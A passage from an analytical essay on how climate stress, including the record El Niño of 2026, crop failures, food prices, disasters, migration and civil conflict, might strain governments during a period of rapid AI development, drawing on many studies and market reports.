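Long-term warming is already close to 1.5°C, so the middle figure applies roughly to the present. Yet recent harvests do not fit a 40 per cent yearly chance of disaster. In *Food prices climb as conflicts and El Niño tighten grain supplies* (November 2026), the World Bank expects world grain supplies in 2026–27 to be the second highest on record, even after this year's losses. The likely explanation is that "failure" in this research means weather associated with poor yields, which is much milder than losing the crop. The direction of change is more reliable than the percentages. In a later study of past weather, *Changing risks of simultaneous global breadbasket failure* (2020), Gaupp and colleagues found that the risk had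 already risen for wheat, maize and soybeans but had fallen for rice, mostly because changes in sunlight favoured the crop.

El Niño can make harvests fail together because it disturbs rainfall on several continents in the same year. In *Synchronous crop failures and climate-forced production variability* (2019), Weston Anderson and colleagues compared crop records with El Niño and three other natural climate patterns. Together the four accounted for 18 per cent of the variation in world production of maize, but only 7 per cent for soybeans and 6 per cent for wheat. Losses in some regions coincided with gains in others, so a pattern that reduced harvests in one country could leave the world total almost unchanged. El Niño was the only one of the four that could cause crop failures around the whole world at once, and it caused the largest such failure in the modern record, in 1983.

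Newer work suggests that models may underestimate how bad the worst years will be. *Risks of synchronized low yields are underestimated in climate and crop model projections* (Kornhuber et al., 2023) examines summers when the jet stream, the band of fast winds high above the middle latitudes, bends into large waves. These waves can hold heat over one region and rain over another for weeks. Several regions were more likely to have low yields at once during such summers. The models reproduced the winds well but mostly underestimated the extreme weather on the ground and the damage to crops.

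### Do high food prices cause unrest?

Riots often follow rises in food prices, but each can cause the other, since unrest also disrupts farming and transport. In *Rising Food Prices, Food Price Volatility, and Social Unrest*, Bellemare (2015) tried to isolate the effect of food prices on unrest, using monthly data for 1990 to 2011. He measured unrest by counting news stories about food riots, and used natural disasters as a source of price changes that rioters could not have caused. Higher food prices led to more unrest, but more volatile prices did not.

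The method works only if disasters affect unrest solely through food prices. That is doubtful, because people may riot over a government's failure to send help after a flood. Journalists may also write more about food riots when food prices are already in the news. Because Bellemare used worldwide totals, his results don't show which countries are at risk.

In *Food Prices and Political Instability*, Arezki and Brückner (2011) compared more than 120 countries using data from 1970 to 2007. In low-income countries, increases in international food prices led to more demonstrations, riots and civil conflict, and to weaker democratic institutions. They found no significant effect on any of these in high-income countries. The damage to institutions probably matters more for the argument about AI, because it can last years longer than a riot, for example when a government suspends elections and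 stays in power.

Regime type matters as well as income. *Global food prices, regime type, and urban unrest in the developing world* (Hendrix and Haggard, 2015) found that high food prices led to more unrest in democracies than in autocracies in major African and Asian cities. Protest is safer in a democracy, and autocrats often keep food cheap in cities at farmers' expense. Some of the unrest after a price shock may therefore reflect political freedom, so riots are an imperfect measure of how much a state has weakened.

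### The dispute over the Arab uprisings

The best-known case for a link between weather and revolution begins in Russia in the summer of 2010, when heat and drought destroyed much of the wheat crop. In August the government banned grain exports, and world food prices rose steeply through the autumn. Protests began in Tunisia in December, and by mid-February 2011 the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt had both lost power. Egypt was the world's largest wheat importer and had bought much of its supply from Russia.

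Lagi, Bertrand and Bar-Yam (2011), in *The Food Crises and Political Instability in North Africa and the Middle East*, found that violent protests in 2008 and 2011 coincided with peaks in world food prices. They proposed a price level above which unrest becomes likely, though two peaks are very few from which to estimate a threshold. The idea was not purely hindsight, because they had warned the American government about unrest from food prices a few days before the Tunisian protests began.

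World prices also affected people less directly than this account implies. Egypt sold heavily subsidised bread, so the higher cost of wheat fell partly on the state budget and partly on people buying other food. The protests in Tunisia started after a street vendor harassed by officials set himself on fire. Demonstrators in both countries complained about corruption, unemployment and police violence. Egyptian crowds chanted for bread, but also for freedom and social justice.

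Food prices passed the threshold again and reached a record in March 2022, but no comparable wave of revolutions followed. Sri Lanka's president fled that July after months of shortages, but the country had also run out of foreign currency to pay for fuel. High food prices alone are evidently not enough to bring down a government. They may have affected when the Arab uprisings began and how many people joined them, which would be enough to make them a risk factor, but nobody has shown how large these effects were.

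### Food markets by early December 2026

So far, the strongest El Niño on record has not produced a food price crisis like that of 2008. The world food price index of the United Nations' Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) peaked in late summer, reaching an almost four-year high in August, as Bhowmik (2026) reported in *"Risk premium" building in food as prices highest since 2022*. In November the index was 1.3 per cent lower than in October and 17.6 per cent below its March 2022 record, but 5.4 per cent higher than a year before (Li, 2026).

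FAO's chief economist, Maximo Torero, excluded rice from his otherwise fairly encouraging outlook. Rice prices rose by 4.8 per cent in November as some Asian buyers returned to the market. Luhn (2026) reports in *El Niño could spark a global food crisis* that the rice harvest is already smaller in India, the largest exporter.

War accounts for a good part of this year's price rises, so attributing them all to climate stress would greatly exaggerate the role of weather. The World Bank attributes a 9 per cent jump in grain prices between July and September to attacks on ships and ports in the Black Sea, dry weather in exporting countries and the first effects of El Niño. Total cereal stocks are growing, but FAO's November outlook explains that this is largely because exporters can't ship wheat out of Russia and Ukraine. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the sea route out of the Persian Gulf,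 has disrupted energy supplies and reduced nitrogen fertiliser production. Fertiliser was at its least affordable between April and June, and farmers who use less of it now will harvest less in 2027.

Grain stocks offer some protection. The World Bank expects maize stocks in 2026–27 to equal 21.5 per cent of annual use, the lowest since 2012–13 but still above the 13.2 per cent of 2010–11, when the Arab uprisings began. The expected ratios for wheat and rice are much higher, at 34 and 37.2 per cent. However, world totals overstate this protection, because grain in a Chinese state reserve or behind a closed Ukrainian port is of little use to importers.

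By late November, India had not announced new limits on its main rice exports. Instead, it had doubled its target for selling rice from its reserves, according to Reuters' *India doubles rice sale target as price concerns loom* (2026). Selling reserves at home can hold down domestic prices without taking rice off the world market. But the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala (2026) reported that the government was considering an export duty of up to 30 per cent on non-basmati rice, with a decision possible in December. The exporters' federation considered immediate curbs unlikely, although domestic prices had risen by 17 per cent, according to the Free Press Journal's *India's Rice Exporters Dodge Immediate Restrictions*. India previously banned exports of broken rice, a cheap grade, from 2022 until March 2025, according to EconoTimes' *PTI Reports IREF Warning Over Possible Indian Broken Rice Export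 Curbs* (2026).

In allAfrica's *How a Record-Breaking El Niño Could Deepen Global Hunger* (2026), Richard Choularton of the World Food Programme says that farmers in Central America have already lost crops or harvested less after a severe drought in the first growing season. Forecasters had predicted the drought before they formally declared an El Niño.

### Forecasts for 2027

The World Bank expects its food price index to rise by 10 per cent in 2026 and 7 per cent in 2027, then fall by 5 per cent in 2028. The two increases compound to about 18 per cent, whereas the price of rice rose by 90 per cent in 2008 alone. If the wars continue and El Niño does more harm than expected, the World Bank thinks the index could be 12 per cent higher than its main forecast for 2027. That would put it above its 2022 level and roughly 32 per cent above its 2025 level.

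Rice remains the most likely source of a worse outcome, since an Indian export duty could set off panic buying and lead other countries to copy the restrictions, as in 2008. Larger stocks make a full repeat less likely. Maize in southern Africa is another worry. FAO expects that South African farmers may plant about 10 per cent less of it because of expensive inputs and the risk of drought. In *The Strongest El Niño Ever Recorded Is Here*, the hunger campaigner Roberts (2026) reports Hausfather's count that southern Africa was drier than normal in six of the eight strongest El Niños since 1957. One of the two exceptions was 1997–98, among the most powerful of the eight.

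The World Food Programme (WFP) estimated in August that by the end of 2027 El Niño could leave at least 49 million more people acutely food insecure, meaning their families could not meet their daily food needs. The total in the 45 countries it studied would rise by 22 per cent, from about 225 million to 274 million. More than 18 million of the additional people would be in eastern and southern Africa and more than 16 million in Latin America and the Caribbean. Central America would have the largest proportional increase, at 83 per cent.

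The figure of 49 million is a projection that WFP based on earlier El Niños, existing levels of hunger and expert judgement. It covers only countries where WFP expected El Niño to make conditions worse. It leaves out places where the rains might improve harvests, so it is not the net effect on the world. The figure could be too low, because WFP made the estimate before the event reached record strength. Early help could reduce the number. WFP calculates from past El Niños that each dollar spent in advance saves between three and seven dollars in losses and relief.

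### Which countries face unrest and which pay more

Food prices will not necessarily cause new unrest in the hungriest countries. Schoenthaler (2026) reports in *UN warns famine risks rising as hunger hotspots increase* that United Nations agencies see the gravest threats in Sudan, South Sudan, Somalia, northern Nigeria and Yemen. The agencies attribute these threats to conflict, displacement and economic hardship as well as extreme weather. Much of the political collapse in these places came before the present El Niño, so their hunger is partly a result of weak government and should not all be counted as a cause of unrest.

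New unrest seems more likely in poor and middle-income countries that import staple foods and have large cities, especially if the government cannot afford subsidies. The Philippines fits this description well. It imports a lot of rice, is a democracy, and was unusually dry from December to April in all eight El Niños that Hausfather examined. A poor harvest there could coincide with an Indian export duty. Egypt is in a better position than in 2010, because its wheat harvest was good and FAO expects it to import less. The price rises now forecast are too modest to make an Asian version of the Arab Spring the most likely outcome, though Luhn mentions a report warning that one could happen.

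Families in rich countries spend a smaller share of their income on food than families in poor countries, and grain accounts for little of the price of a loaf. A food shock there mainly raises the cost of living, which voters may blame on whoever is in office. After the inflation of 2021 to 2023, governing parties lost votes in nearly all the rich democracies that held elections in 2024, although energy and housing costs were also major causes. The United States exports grain, and China holds enormous wheat reserves. A food shock on the scale now forecast would probably make life more expensive in these two countries, which matter most for AI, but it would be unlikely to cause unrest there.

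## Disasters, migration and the strain on governments

A storm or flood can weaken a government without affecting the food supply. The state has to pay for repairs, voters judge how ministers handled the emergency, and some people who lost homes or farms move elsewhere. These effects can reach rich countries, including the United States, more directly than higher grain prices do. Most of the evidence still concerns the second premise, that climate stress weakens institutions.

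### What disasters cost and who pays

The world as a whole can afford the losses from natural disasters. *Climate change presses on* (2026), an annual count by Munich Re, a company that insures other insurers, puts these losses at 224 billion dollars in 2025, about 0.2 per cent of world output. Weather caused 92 per cent of them. The total was below the ten-year average of 266 billion dollars, partly because, for the first time in ten years, no hurricane struck the American mainland. Munich Re's *Natural disasters in the first half of 2026* (2026) puts losses for those six months at 112 billion dollars, almost exactly the ten-year average for that part of the year. An earthquake in Venezuela, unrelated to the climate, caused more than a quarter of those losses.

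A single storm can be ruinous for a small country. Hurricane Melissa caused losses of about 9.8 billion dollars in the Caribbean in 2025, most of them in Jamaica, whose annual output is around 20 billion dollars. Insurers covered about 3 billion dollars of the total. Families and governments have to cover what insurers do not, and Mozambique had almost no insurance against the cyclone that hit it in March 2025.

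Munich Re's totals leave out losses from heatwaves and droughts, which may do more lasting economic harm than storms. *The effects of temperature and rainfall anomalies on Mexican inflation* (2025) surveys earlier research and reports that droughts cause persistent losses of output, while many other disasters have little effect on the economy as a whole. It also reports that abnormal temperatures and rainfall worsen public finances, especially in countries with little room to borrow. El Niño is therefore likely to strain the budgets of dry, indebted countries more than Munich Re's totals suggest.

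### When insurers withdraw

In rich countries, insurance normally spreads the cost of a disaster across many people and several years. This works less well where insurers raise prices sharply or leave. American mortgage lenders require insurance on a house, so an uninsurable house is hard to sell. House prices then fall, which reduces the property taxes that pay for local services. State governments often respond by setting up insurers of last resort, but this concentrates the riskiest houses in a single insurer. California's insurer of last resort had to raise a billion dollars from private insurers after the Los Angeles fires of January 2025.

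The best American data come from a Treasury analysis of 246 million home insurance policies from 2018 to 2022. Brookings' *Homeowners Insurance in an Era of Climate Change* reports that insurers were about 80 per cent more likely to refuse to renew a policy in the ZIP codes with the highest expected climate losses than in those with the lowest. Claims averaged $24,000 in the riskiest ZIP codes and $19,000 in the safest. Average premiums rose 8.7 per cent faster than inflation, according to Claims Journal's *Treasury’s FIO Releases ‘Flawed’ Homeowners Insurance Report, Industry Says* (2025). The insurance industry disputed the analysis, which has no data for 2023 or 2024.

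The comparison between districts shows where insurers see the most danger, but not how much of it comes from warming. A coastal town would be a bad risk in any climate, and building costs also rose quickly in those years. Insurers' withdrawal is a serious problem for some states and cities. It would become a problem for the federal government mainly if Congress took over the losses.

### The dispute over economic damage

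Heat adds to the direct losses by reducing what people produce. Estimates of this damage differ by a factor of ten or more. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK), published the best-known recent estimate in *The economic commitment of climate change* (2024), which they retracted in December 2025. They had studied how temperature and rainfall affected growth in more than 1,600 regions over about forty years, and projected that incomes by the middle of the century would be 19 per cent lower than without further climate change.

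One problem was the data for Uzbekistan, which PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces to the use of market exchange rates instead of purchasing power rates to convert the figures for 1995 to 1999. This created a large false jump in income between 1999 and 2000, which entered the model as real growth. The error affected distant projections most. The original paper projected a loss of 62 per cent by 2100, about three times as large as similar earlier estimates, but the results without Uzbekistan were close to those estimates, according to Retraction Watch (2025).

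The other problem was that neighbouring regions tend to boom and slump together, so 1,600 regions provide much less information than 1,600 independent ones would, which makes the estimate less certain. Kotz and his co-authors corrected the data and allowed for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate barely changed, falling to 17 per cent, but the likely range widened from 11–29 per cent to 6–31 per cent. Christof Schötz, one of the critics, told Retraction Watch that the revised analysis still ignores strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* describes a further criticism, that the model probably exaggerates damage by adding up delayed effects over too many years. The institute defends the general finding because its own estimates, from different data, are of a similar size.

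A loss of 6 per cent would be comparable in size to a severe recession, and one of 31 per cent to the Great Depression, so governments can learn little from the revised estimate about what to prepare for. Either loss would build gradually. An income 17 per cent lower after 26 years means that growth was about 0.7 percentage points a year slower than it would have been. In a country that normally grows by 2 per cent a year, people would still get richer, but ministers would have much less new money to spend.

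Bilal and Känzig (2024) estimate even larger losses in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change*, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2026. Most earlier research compared how countries' economies responded to their own temperatures, and found that 1°C of permanent warming lowered output by 1 to 3 per cent. But droughts, storms and heavy rain depend on the temperature of the whole planet, particularly the oceans, and comparing countries cancels out anything that affects them all in the same year. Bilal and Känzig therefore studied how the world economy performed after years when the whole planet was unusually warm.

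One set of data covers 173 countries since 1960 and another covers 43 countries since 1860. In the first, a temporary rise of 1°C lowered world output per person by 14 per cent after six years, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 6 to 22 per cent. In the second, the loss reached 18 per cent after five years. Output did not fully recover within ten years in either set. Converting these results to a permanent rise of 1°C gives losses of 22 and 34 per cent. Extreme weather accounted for about half of the effect.

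The main objection is that there is only one world, so nobody can compare a warm year with a cool year that was otherwise the same. The 1972–73 El Niño came just before an oil crisis, and the 1997–98 El Niño overlapped with the Asian financial crisis. *Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025), a review of damage estimates, excludes Bilal and Känzig's results because their method makes it harder to rule out such coincidences. When Bilal and Känzig controlled for recessions, interest rates and commodity prices, or left out variation due to El Niño and volcanic eruptions, their results changed little. These tests make a simple coincidence less likely, but about 60 or even 160 years of data contain few independent large shocks.

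To show how much the disagreement matters for the AI transition, the table multiplies each estimate in the two sets by the warming expected after 2026, which is 0.06–0.07°C by 2028 and 0.25–0.31°C by 2035. The losses would take some years to develop fully.

| Estimate | Loss per 1°C of permanent warming | Eventual loss from warming by 2028 | Eventual loss from warming by 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier country studies | 1–3% | 0.1–0.2% | 0.3–0.9% |
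| Bilal and Känzig | 22–34% | 1.3–2.4% | 5.5–10.5% |

Further warming will hardly affect public budgets before 2035 if the earlier studies are right, but if Bilal and Känzig are right, it could cost as much as a serious recession without a full recovery. The present El Niño would also matter. If it makes 2027 warmer than the long-term trend by 0.3°C, their estimate for a temporary shock implies a loss of about 4 per cent of world output, greatest around 2033. The true figure would probably be smaller, because the warm spells they studied lasted longer than most El Niños. Their estimate from country temperatures implies a loss of only about 0.3 per cent.

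Bilal and Känzig, whose estimate of economic damage from warming is among the higher ones, calculate that world output per person would be over 20 per cent higher today if the planet had not warmed since 1960. If that is right, most people did not notice an enormous loss. Governments seem to cope better with growth that never happened than with a sudden fall in income, so even a large estimate of economic damage doesn't translate directly into political damage.

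### From lost output to public debt

In Britain, for example, the fiscal watchdog, the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), has tried to estimate how climate damage would affect the public finances. In the Environmental Audit Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Tom Josephs of the OBR described a scenario in which 3°C of warming this century leaves British output about 8 per cent lower in fifty years and public debt higher by around 60 per cent of annual output. Evans (2025), in *OBR*, explains that most of the extra borrowing comes from lower tax receipts rather than repairs.

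The dispute over the paper by Kotz and his co-authors also matters for this forecast, because the OBR takes its damage estimates from the Network for Greening the Financial System, a group of central banks and supervisors that had based its latest scenarios on that paper. Josephs still described the network's work as the most credible available, but stressed that each step from temperature to weather, output and debt adds uncertainty. The OBR's *Risks around the estimates of climate damage costs* describes several ways the true cost could be higher, for example if insurers retreat and force the government to cover more losses.

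Other pressures on the budget are much larger. The OBR's *Fiscal risks and sustainability* (2026) has a baseline in which British debt reaches 300 per cent of annual output by 2075–76, mainly because of health care and pensions for an older population. The timing is also late for the AI transition, for which a sharp loss in the next few years would matter more. British tax and other receipts equal about 41 per cent of output, so a 4 per cent fall in output would cost the state about 1.6 per cent of output a year, nearly half of what the government plans to spend on core defence by 2035. Expensive new programmes, such as income support for people who lose work to AI, would be easy to postpone. The government might also cut spending on reducing emissions, which is part of the worry about derailment risk, the risk that climate shocks destroy a society's ability to deal with climate change.

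### How voters judge governments after disasters

Voters can punish a government for bad weather. In *Democracy for Realists* (2016), Achen and Bartels compared American presidential elections with rainfall in each state over the twentieth century and found that the president's party did worse in states that were unusually dry or wet. They estimated that Al Gore lost 2.8 million votes this way in 2000, in an election decided by 537 votes in Florida. Many other things could also have changed so close a result, but a small effect on voters can decide who governs a country, including one that leads in AI.

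Voters usually respond more to how the government handles a disaster than to the disaster itself. In *Make It Rain?* (2011), Gasper and Reeves compared American counties and found that voters punished presidents and state governors for severe weather damage. The effects were much larger when a governor asked for federal help and the president refused. The president then lost votes and the governor gained them. This suggests that many voters can distinguish damage outside a politician's control from poor government.

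A government that responds well to a disaster can even gain votes. The river Elbe flooded eastern Germany in August 2002, a few weeks before a national election, and Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government quickly sent soldiers and money. Bechtel and Hainmueller compared flooded and unflooded districts in *How Lasting Is Voter Gratitude?* (2011) and found that the response raised the governing Social Democrats' share of the vote in flooded districts by about 7 percentage points. About a quarter of that gain remained at the 2005 election, and none at the next one. If gratitude faded at a steady rate, it halved about every eighteen months. The political effects of a disaster in 2027 could therefore still be present in 2028 but would mostly be gone by the early 2030s. Anger might last longer, especially when people have not got their homes back.

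Organising disaster relief does not always win a politician votes. Herbert Hoover became famous for organising relief after the Mississippi flood of 1927, but Heersink, Peterson and Jenkins found in *Disasters and Elections* (2017) that the flood reduced his vote share in the affected counties by about 10 percentage points in the 1928 presidential election.

Voters also give politicians little reason to prepare for disasters. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Healy and Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on prevention. They estimated that a dollar of prevention saved about fifteen dollars of later damage. Politicians who follow these incentives will spend too little on prevention and so face more emergencies.

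### Trust and the drift towards autocracy

A lasting loss of trust in public institutions would be more worrying than a lost election, which is normal in a democracy. Here too, the results depend on what the state does. Carlin, Love and Zechmeister found that after Chile's 2010 earthquake and tsunami, people whose homes were damaged rated their local government lower and supported democratic values less than others did. Chile's disaster was not a climate event, but storm victims face many of the same delays and losses. The survey was done after the earthquake, so some of the difference between victims and others could have existed before it.

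During the Russian heatwave of 2010, wildfires burned some villages and spared others nearby, largely because of the wind. Lazarev and colleagues compared the two in *Trial by Fire* (2014) and found more support for the authorities in the burned villages, from the local administration up to Vladimir Putin. The government had provided new houses and generous compensation. This is evidence that disasters don't always weaken a state, but it is less reassuring about democracy, because the extra support went to an authoritarian government.

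Rahman, Anbarci and Ulubaşoğlu argue in *"Storm autocracies"* (2022) that people who need relief may tolerate repression from a leader who provides it. In the Dominican Republic, for example, a hurricane destroyed much of the capital in September 1930, weeks after Rafael Trujillo became president. He used emergency powers to consolidate his rule, which lasted three decades. The paper tests the idea on island countries, where storms are frequent and politicians cannot choose when they strike. In the year after a storm, a standard democracy score fell by about 4 per cent on average, which is less than one point on the 21-point scale.

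A small average decline could hide a few large ones, which would be more dangerous than a slight decline everywhere. But the finding may not apply to large countries. A hurricane can devastate a whole island and make nearly everyone depend on the central government. In the United States, a hurricane usually damages a few states, while courts, newspapers and opposition politicians elsewhere carry on as before.

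By contrast, Brückner and Ciccone found in *Rain and the Democratic Window of Opportunity* (2011) that democratic institutions in sub-Saharan Africa tended to improve after years of low rainfall. When a drought temporarily lowered national income by 1 per cent, the chance of a transition to democracy rose by 1.3 percentage points. They argue that poor people have less to lose from revolt in a bad year, so rulers make concessions to keep the peace. High world food prices, however, seem to weaken democratic institutions in poor countries. The political effect therefore appears to depend on the kind of shock and on whether people need the ruler's help or threaten the ruler's position. Climate stress does not consistently produce autocracy, though it does seem to make politics less predictable.

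### How many people would move

Predictions of climate migration have a poor record. In 2005, researchers at the United Nations University warned of 50 million environmental refugees by 2010, and no such movement occurred. Climate migration is hard to predict partly because very few people move only because of the climate. A farmer who leaves after a drought may also be in debt, have a cousin in the city and fear a local militia.

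The World Bank's *Groundswell* reports are the most careful attempt to estimate total climate migration. The second (Clement and colleagues, 2021) projects that as many as 216 million people could move within their own countries by 2050 because of the gradual effects of climate change. Sub-Saharan Africa accounts for 86 million of these, East Asia and the Pacific for 49 million and South Asia for 40 million. The total is about 3 per cent of the projected population of the six regions covered.

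The model divides each country into small squares and estimates how attractive each will be to live in, taking into account water, crop yields, rising seas and the pull of existing towns. It then repeats the projection without the climate effects and counts the difference in where people live. The total therefore depends heavily on how people responded to such conditions in the past and on how well governments help them to stay.

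The figure of 216 million is also the top of the range, and assumes high emissions and very unequal development. The World Bank estimates that early action on both could reduce it by up to 80 per cent, to 44 million. The total could also be higher, because the model leaves out sudden disasters such as hurricanes and does not cover rich countries, most of the Middle East or many small islands. Critics such as Boas and colleagues, in *Climate migration myths* (2019), accept that climate change affects where people live but object to the picture of a mass movement towards rich countries.

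The number of people displaced by rising seas depends heavily on adaptation. As 80,000 Hours points out, a one-metre rise would displace around half a billion people if nobody built defences. With defences, the IPCC expects even a two-metre rise to displace only hundreds of thousands. The half-billion figure is a count of people living on low ground, so it is a poor prediction of how many will leave.

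### Why few of them would reach rich countries

*Groundswell* counts only people who move within their own countries, so its highest projection of 216 million includes no one crossing into Europe or the United States. Some of them might move abroad later. The projection averages about 7.2 million people a year over thirty years. If one in fifty eventually continued to a rich country, rich countries together would receive around 144,000 extra arrivals a year. By comparison, more than 1.2 million people applied for asylum in the European Union in 2015 alone. The one-in-fifty share is only an assumption, but it would have to be about eight times as high for climate migration to match that number.

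Climate damage can make people too poor to move abroad. In the model in Benveniste, Oppenheimer and Fleurbaey's *Climate change increases resource-constrained international immobility* (2022), climate change reduces emigration among the poorest people by over 10 per cent in 2100 under medium assumptions about warming and development. With worse damage, the reduction reaches 35 per cent. Cattaneo and Peri's *The migration response to increasing temperatures* (2016) found a similar pattern in past data, with higher temperatures increasing emigration from middle-income countries but reducing it from the poorest countries. People who cannot leave may suffer more than those who can, but they do not add to the pressure on rich countries' borders.

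The strongest evidence for climate-driven migration into Europe comes from Missirian and Schlenker's *Asylum applications respond to temperature fluctuations* (2017). The paper compares asylum applications from 103 countries between 2000 and 2014 with the weather in each country's maize-growing areas. Applications rose when the growing season was much hotter or cooler than the best temperature for maize, about 20°C. The European Union received an average of 351,000 applications a year from these countries. By the end of the century, the paper projects 98,000 more a year with moderate warming, a rise of 28 per cent, and 660,000 more with very high emissions.

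Even if they are right, the moderate projection adds only about 25,000 asylum applications a year by 2035, assuming a steady increase. The link may also be weaker than they found. In *Climate, conflict and forced migration* (2019), Abel and colleagues found that drought led to asylum flows by contributing to conflict only between 2010 and 2012, the period of the Arab uprisings. In *Climatic conditions are weak predictors of asylum migration* (2021), Schutte and colleagues found that violence and political repression predicted asylum applications far better than the weather did. Climate stress might still cause large refugee flows by helping to start a war, but people leaving failing farms in peacetime would add far fewer refugees. Even in wartime, about two thirds of refugees stay in a neighbouring country.

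Drought in Central America is more directly connected to the United States. Bermeo and Leblang found in *Climate, violence, and Honduran migration to the United States* (2021) that more Honduran families arrived at the American border after dry years, particularly from areas with many murders. The present El Niño has already brought severe drought to the region. But border policy can outweigh any effect of the weather. American border agents caught fewer people in the 2025 fiscal year than in any year since about 1970, after enforcement became much harsher.

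### How arrivals change votes

Even modest migration can have large political consequences. The people who sought asylum in the European Union in 2015 equalled about a quarter of one per cent of its population, yet disputes over where they should live divided its governments for years. In Germany, the far-right Alternative for Germany, which had no seats in the national parliament in 2015, won 12.6 per cent of the vote in the 2017 federal election.

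Studies of particular places help to separate the effect of refugees from other causes of far-right support. *Waking Up the Golden Dawn* (Dinas and colleagues, 2019) compared Greek islands close to the Turkish coast, where large numbers of people arrived by boat in 2015, with similar islands slightly further away, where very few did. Arrivals raised the vote for Golden Dawn, an extreme-right party, by 2 percentage points. This was a 44 per cent increase, but the party started from a low level and remained far from power.

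Evidence from Denmark covers a longer period. From 1986 to 1998, the Danish government distributed refugees between municipalities with little regard to where they wanted to live. In *Refugee Migration and Electoral Outcomes* (2019), Dustmann, Vasiljeva and Damm found that larger numbers of refugees increased votes for anti-immigration parties everywhere except the biggest cities.

The kind of contact also seems to matter. Steinmayr's *Contact versus Exposure* (2021) compared towns in Upper Austria, relying on the fact that only some happened to have large empty buildings suitable for housing refugees. Support for the far-right Freedom Party was a few percentage points lower in towns that hosted refugees for months than in similar towns that hosted none. Its support rose in places that mainly saw refugees passing through on the way to Germany. The party's total in the region still doubled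 in 2015, from 15 to 30 per cent, so television and national debate may have influenced more voters than direct contact did.

None of these studies isolates people who moved because of the climate, but voters would probably react to those migrants much as they do to others. Although climate change looks likely to add little to future migration, governments may face a backlash if people think the border is out of control, however many migrants arrive. A backlash could bring parties that distrust international agreements to power, particularly in Europe. The same could happen in the United States, though the recent fall in arrivals shows how much its government can limit migration. China takes in very few refugees, so migration is unlikely to cause political strain there.

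## Armed conflict and tension between states

A war can displace millions, wreck a government and draw in foreign armies. If drought and heat make wars more likely, climate stress could damage politics far from the places it affects directly. Most research on this question concerns civil conflict in poor countries. That research is relevant to the second premise, that climate stress weakens institutions and cooperation. The third premise depends much more on relations between great powers, for which there is little direct evidence.

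### El Niño and civil conflict

The Pacific swings between El Niño and its cool opposite, La Niña, regardless of what governments do, which makes the cycle close to an experiment on weather and war. In *Civil conflicts are associated with the global climate*, Hsiang, Meng and Cane (2011) compared the same countries in both kinds of year between 1950 and 2004. They counted a civil conflict as new when fighting between a government and an organised opponent killed more than 25 people and the dispute had been quiet for at least two years beforehand.

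In countries where El Niño strongly affects local temperatures, most of them in the tropics, the yearly chance of a new conflict was 3 per cent in La Niña years and 6 per cent in El Niño years. In other countries it was 2 per cent in both, which makes it less likely that an unrelated world event explains the difference. About 90 countries were strongly affected, so the increase amounts to nearly three more conflicts in an El Niño year than in a La Niña year. The effect was largest in the poorest of these countries, though the data cannot show whether poverty made them sensitive to El Niño or El Niño had helped to keep them poor.

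Hsiang and colleagues calculated that El Niño may have had a role in 21 per cent of all civil conflicts since 1950. El Niño is a natural cycle, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of global warming, and they warn that their results might not apply to gradual warming. About 40 per cent of the conflicts linked to El Niño may have happened anyway, only later, although this estimate is not statistically significant. A change of timing could still matter for the AI transition if it moved a war from 2032 to 2027.

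Newer research with more detailed data suggests that drought is the main problem. Rice University's *Climate patterns may shape where violent conflict risks are amplified* describes work by Tyler Bagwell and colleagues, who mapped more than 500 outbreaks of conflict between 1950 and 2023. El Niño again raised the risk, but mainly where it brings dry weather, and they found no credible link where it brings rain. According to Inside Climate News' *Some Climate Shocks Can Increase the Likelihood of War*, the risk appeared only when drought passed certain thresholds, rather than growing steadily with its severity. If so, the present record El Niño could push places over a threshold that weaker El Niños did not reach. Southern Africa and Central America are among the most exposed regions.

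El Niño can also reduce violence. *Climate, Crops, and Postharvest Conflict* (2023) looked at farming areas in the months after harvest, when armed groups have the most to take. In areas with average exposure, a moderate El Niño reduced violence against civilians by just over 3 per cent, and fighting between armed groups by slightly less. The two sets of findings are compatible, because a drought could help start a new rebellion in one country while leaving existing militias elsewhere with less food to steal. It is therefore unsafe to assume that every kind of violence will increase in 2027.

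### The dispute over the average effect

To estimate the size of the effect, Burke, Hsiang and Miguel (2015), in *Climate and Conflict*, averaged the results of 55 studies. They measured weather in standard deviations, which reflect how much the weather in a place normally varies. Roughly one year in six is more than one standard deviation hotter than average. A temperature increase of one standard deviation raised conflict between groups by 11.3 per cent and violence between individuals by 2.4 per cent. These increases are proportional, so a country with a 3 per cent chance of conflict would have a chance of about 3.3 per cent.

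An earlier version of this work, with an almost identical estimate of 11.1 per cent, had already drawn a reply from 26 researchers. In *One effect to rule them all?*, Buhaug, Nordkvelle and colleagues (2014) pointed out that 19 of the 22 studies of modern conflict between groups included African countries. Many were therefore counting the same wars, which made the average look much more precise than it was. The studies also covered very different events, from non-violent land occupations to major civil wars. The average included only one peer-reviewed result on national rainfall and civil conflict, and left out several later papers that reached other conclusions.

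Buhaug and colleagues repeated the calculation for civil conflict alone, using all the main climate measures in each study and the weather of the previous period. The average increase fell to 3.5 per cent, with a range that ran from large decreases to large increases. They did not regard 3.5 per cent as the true figure either, and compared the exercise to averaging the prices of apples and oranges. In *Reconciling Climate-Conflict Meta-Analyses*, Hsiang, Burke and Miguel (2014) replied that their critics had misclassified studies and made coding errors, and that correcting these restored the original result.

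Later estimates of the effect are smaller, and so closer to the critics' view, but they still indicate that it exists. *New Evidence on the Economics of Climate and Conflict* (2024), by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel with Joel Ferguson, found smaller average effects that were still highly statistically significant. The International Growth Centre, a research organisation that advises developing countries, reports in *Does climate change cause conflict* that the new estimate is about 2.5 per cent more violence between groups for a moderate worsening of the climate. *Climate change and conflict*, a summary of the work by Burke, Hsiang and Miguel, projects from 80 studies that group conflict will increase by 4.9 to 9.8 per cent by 2050 if people adapt no better than they did in the past.

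*The impacts of climate variability on conflict risk in conflict-prone regions worldwide* gives a still lower figure, using one method for small squares of land in many countries from 2000 to 2019. Unusual heat increased the risk of conflict in these squares by 0.81 per cent, and extreme rainfall increased it by 2.53 per cent.

| Estimate | Kind of conflict | Increase after a moderate climate shock |
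|---|---|---|
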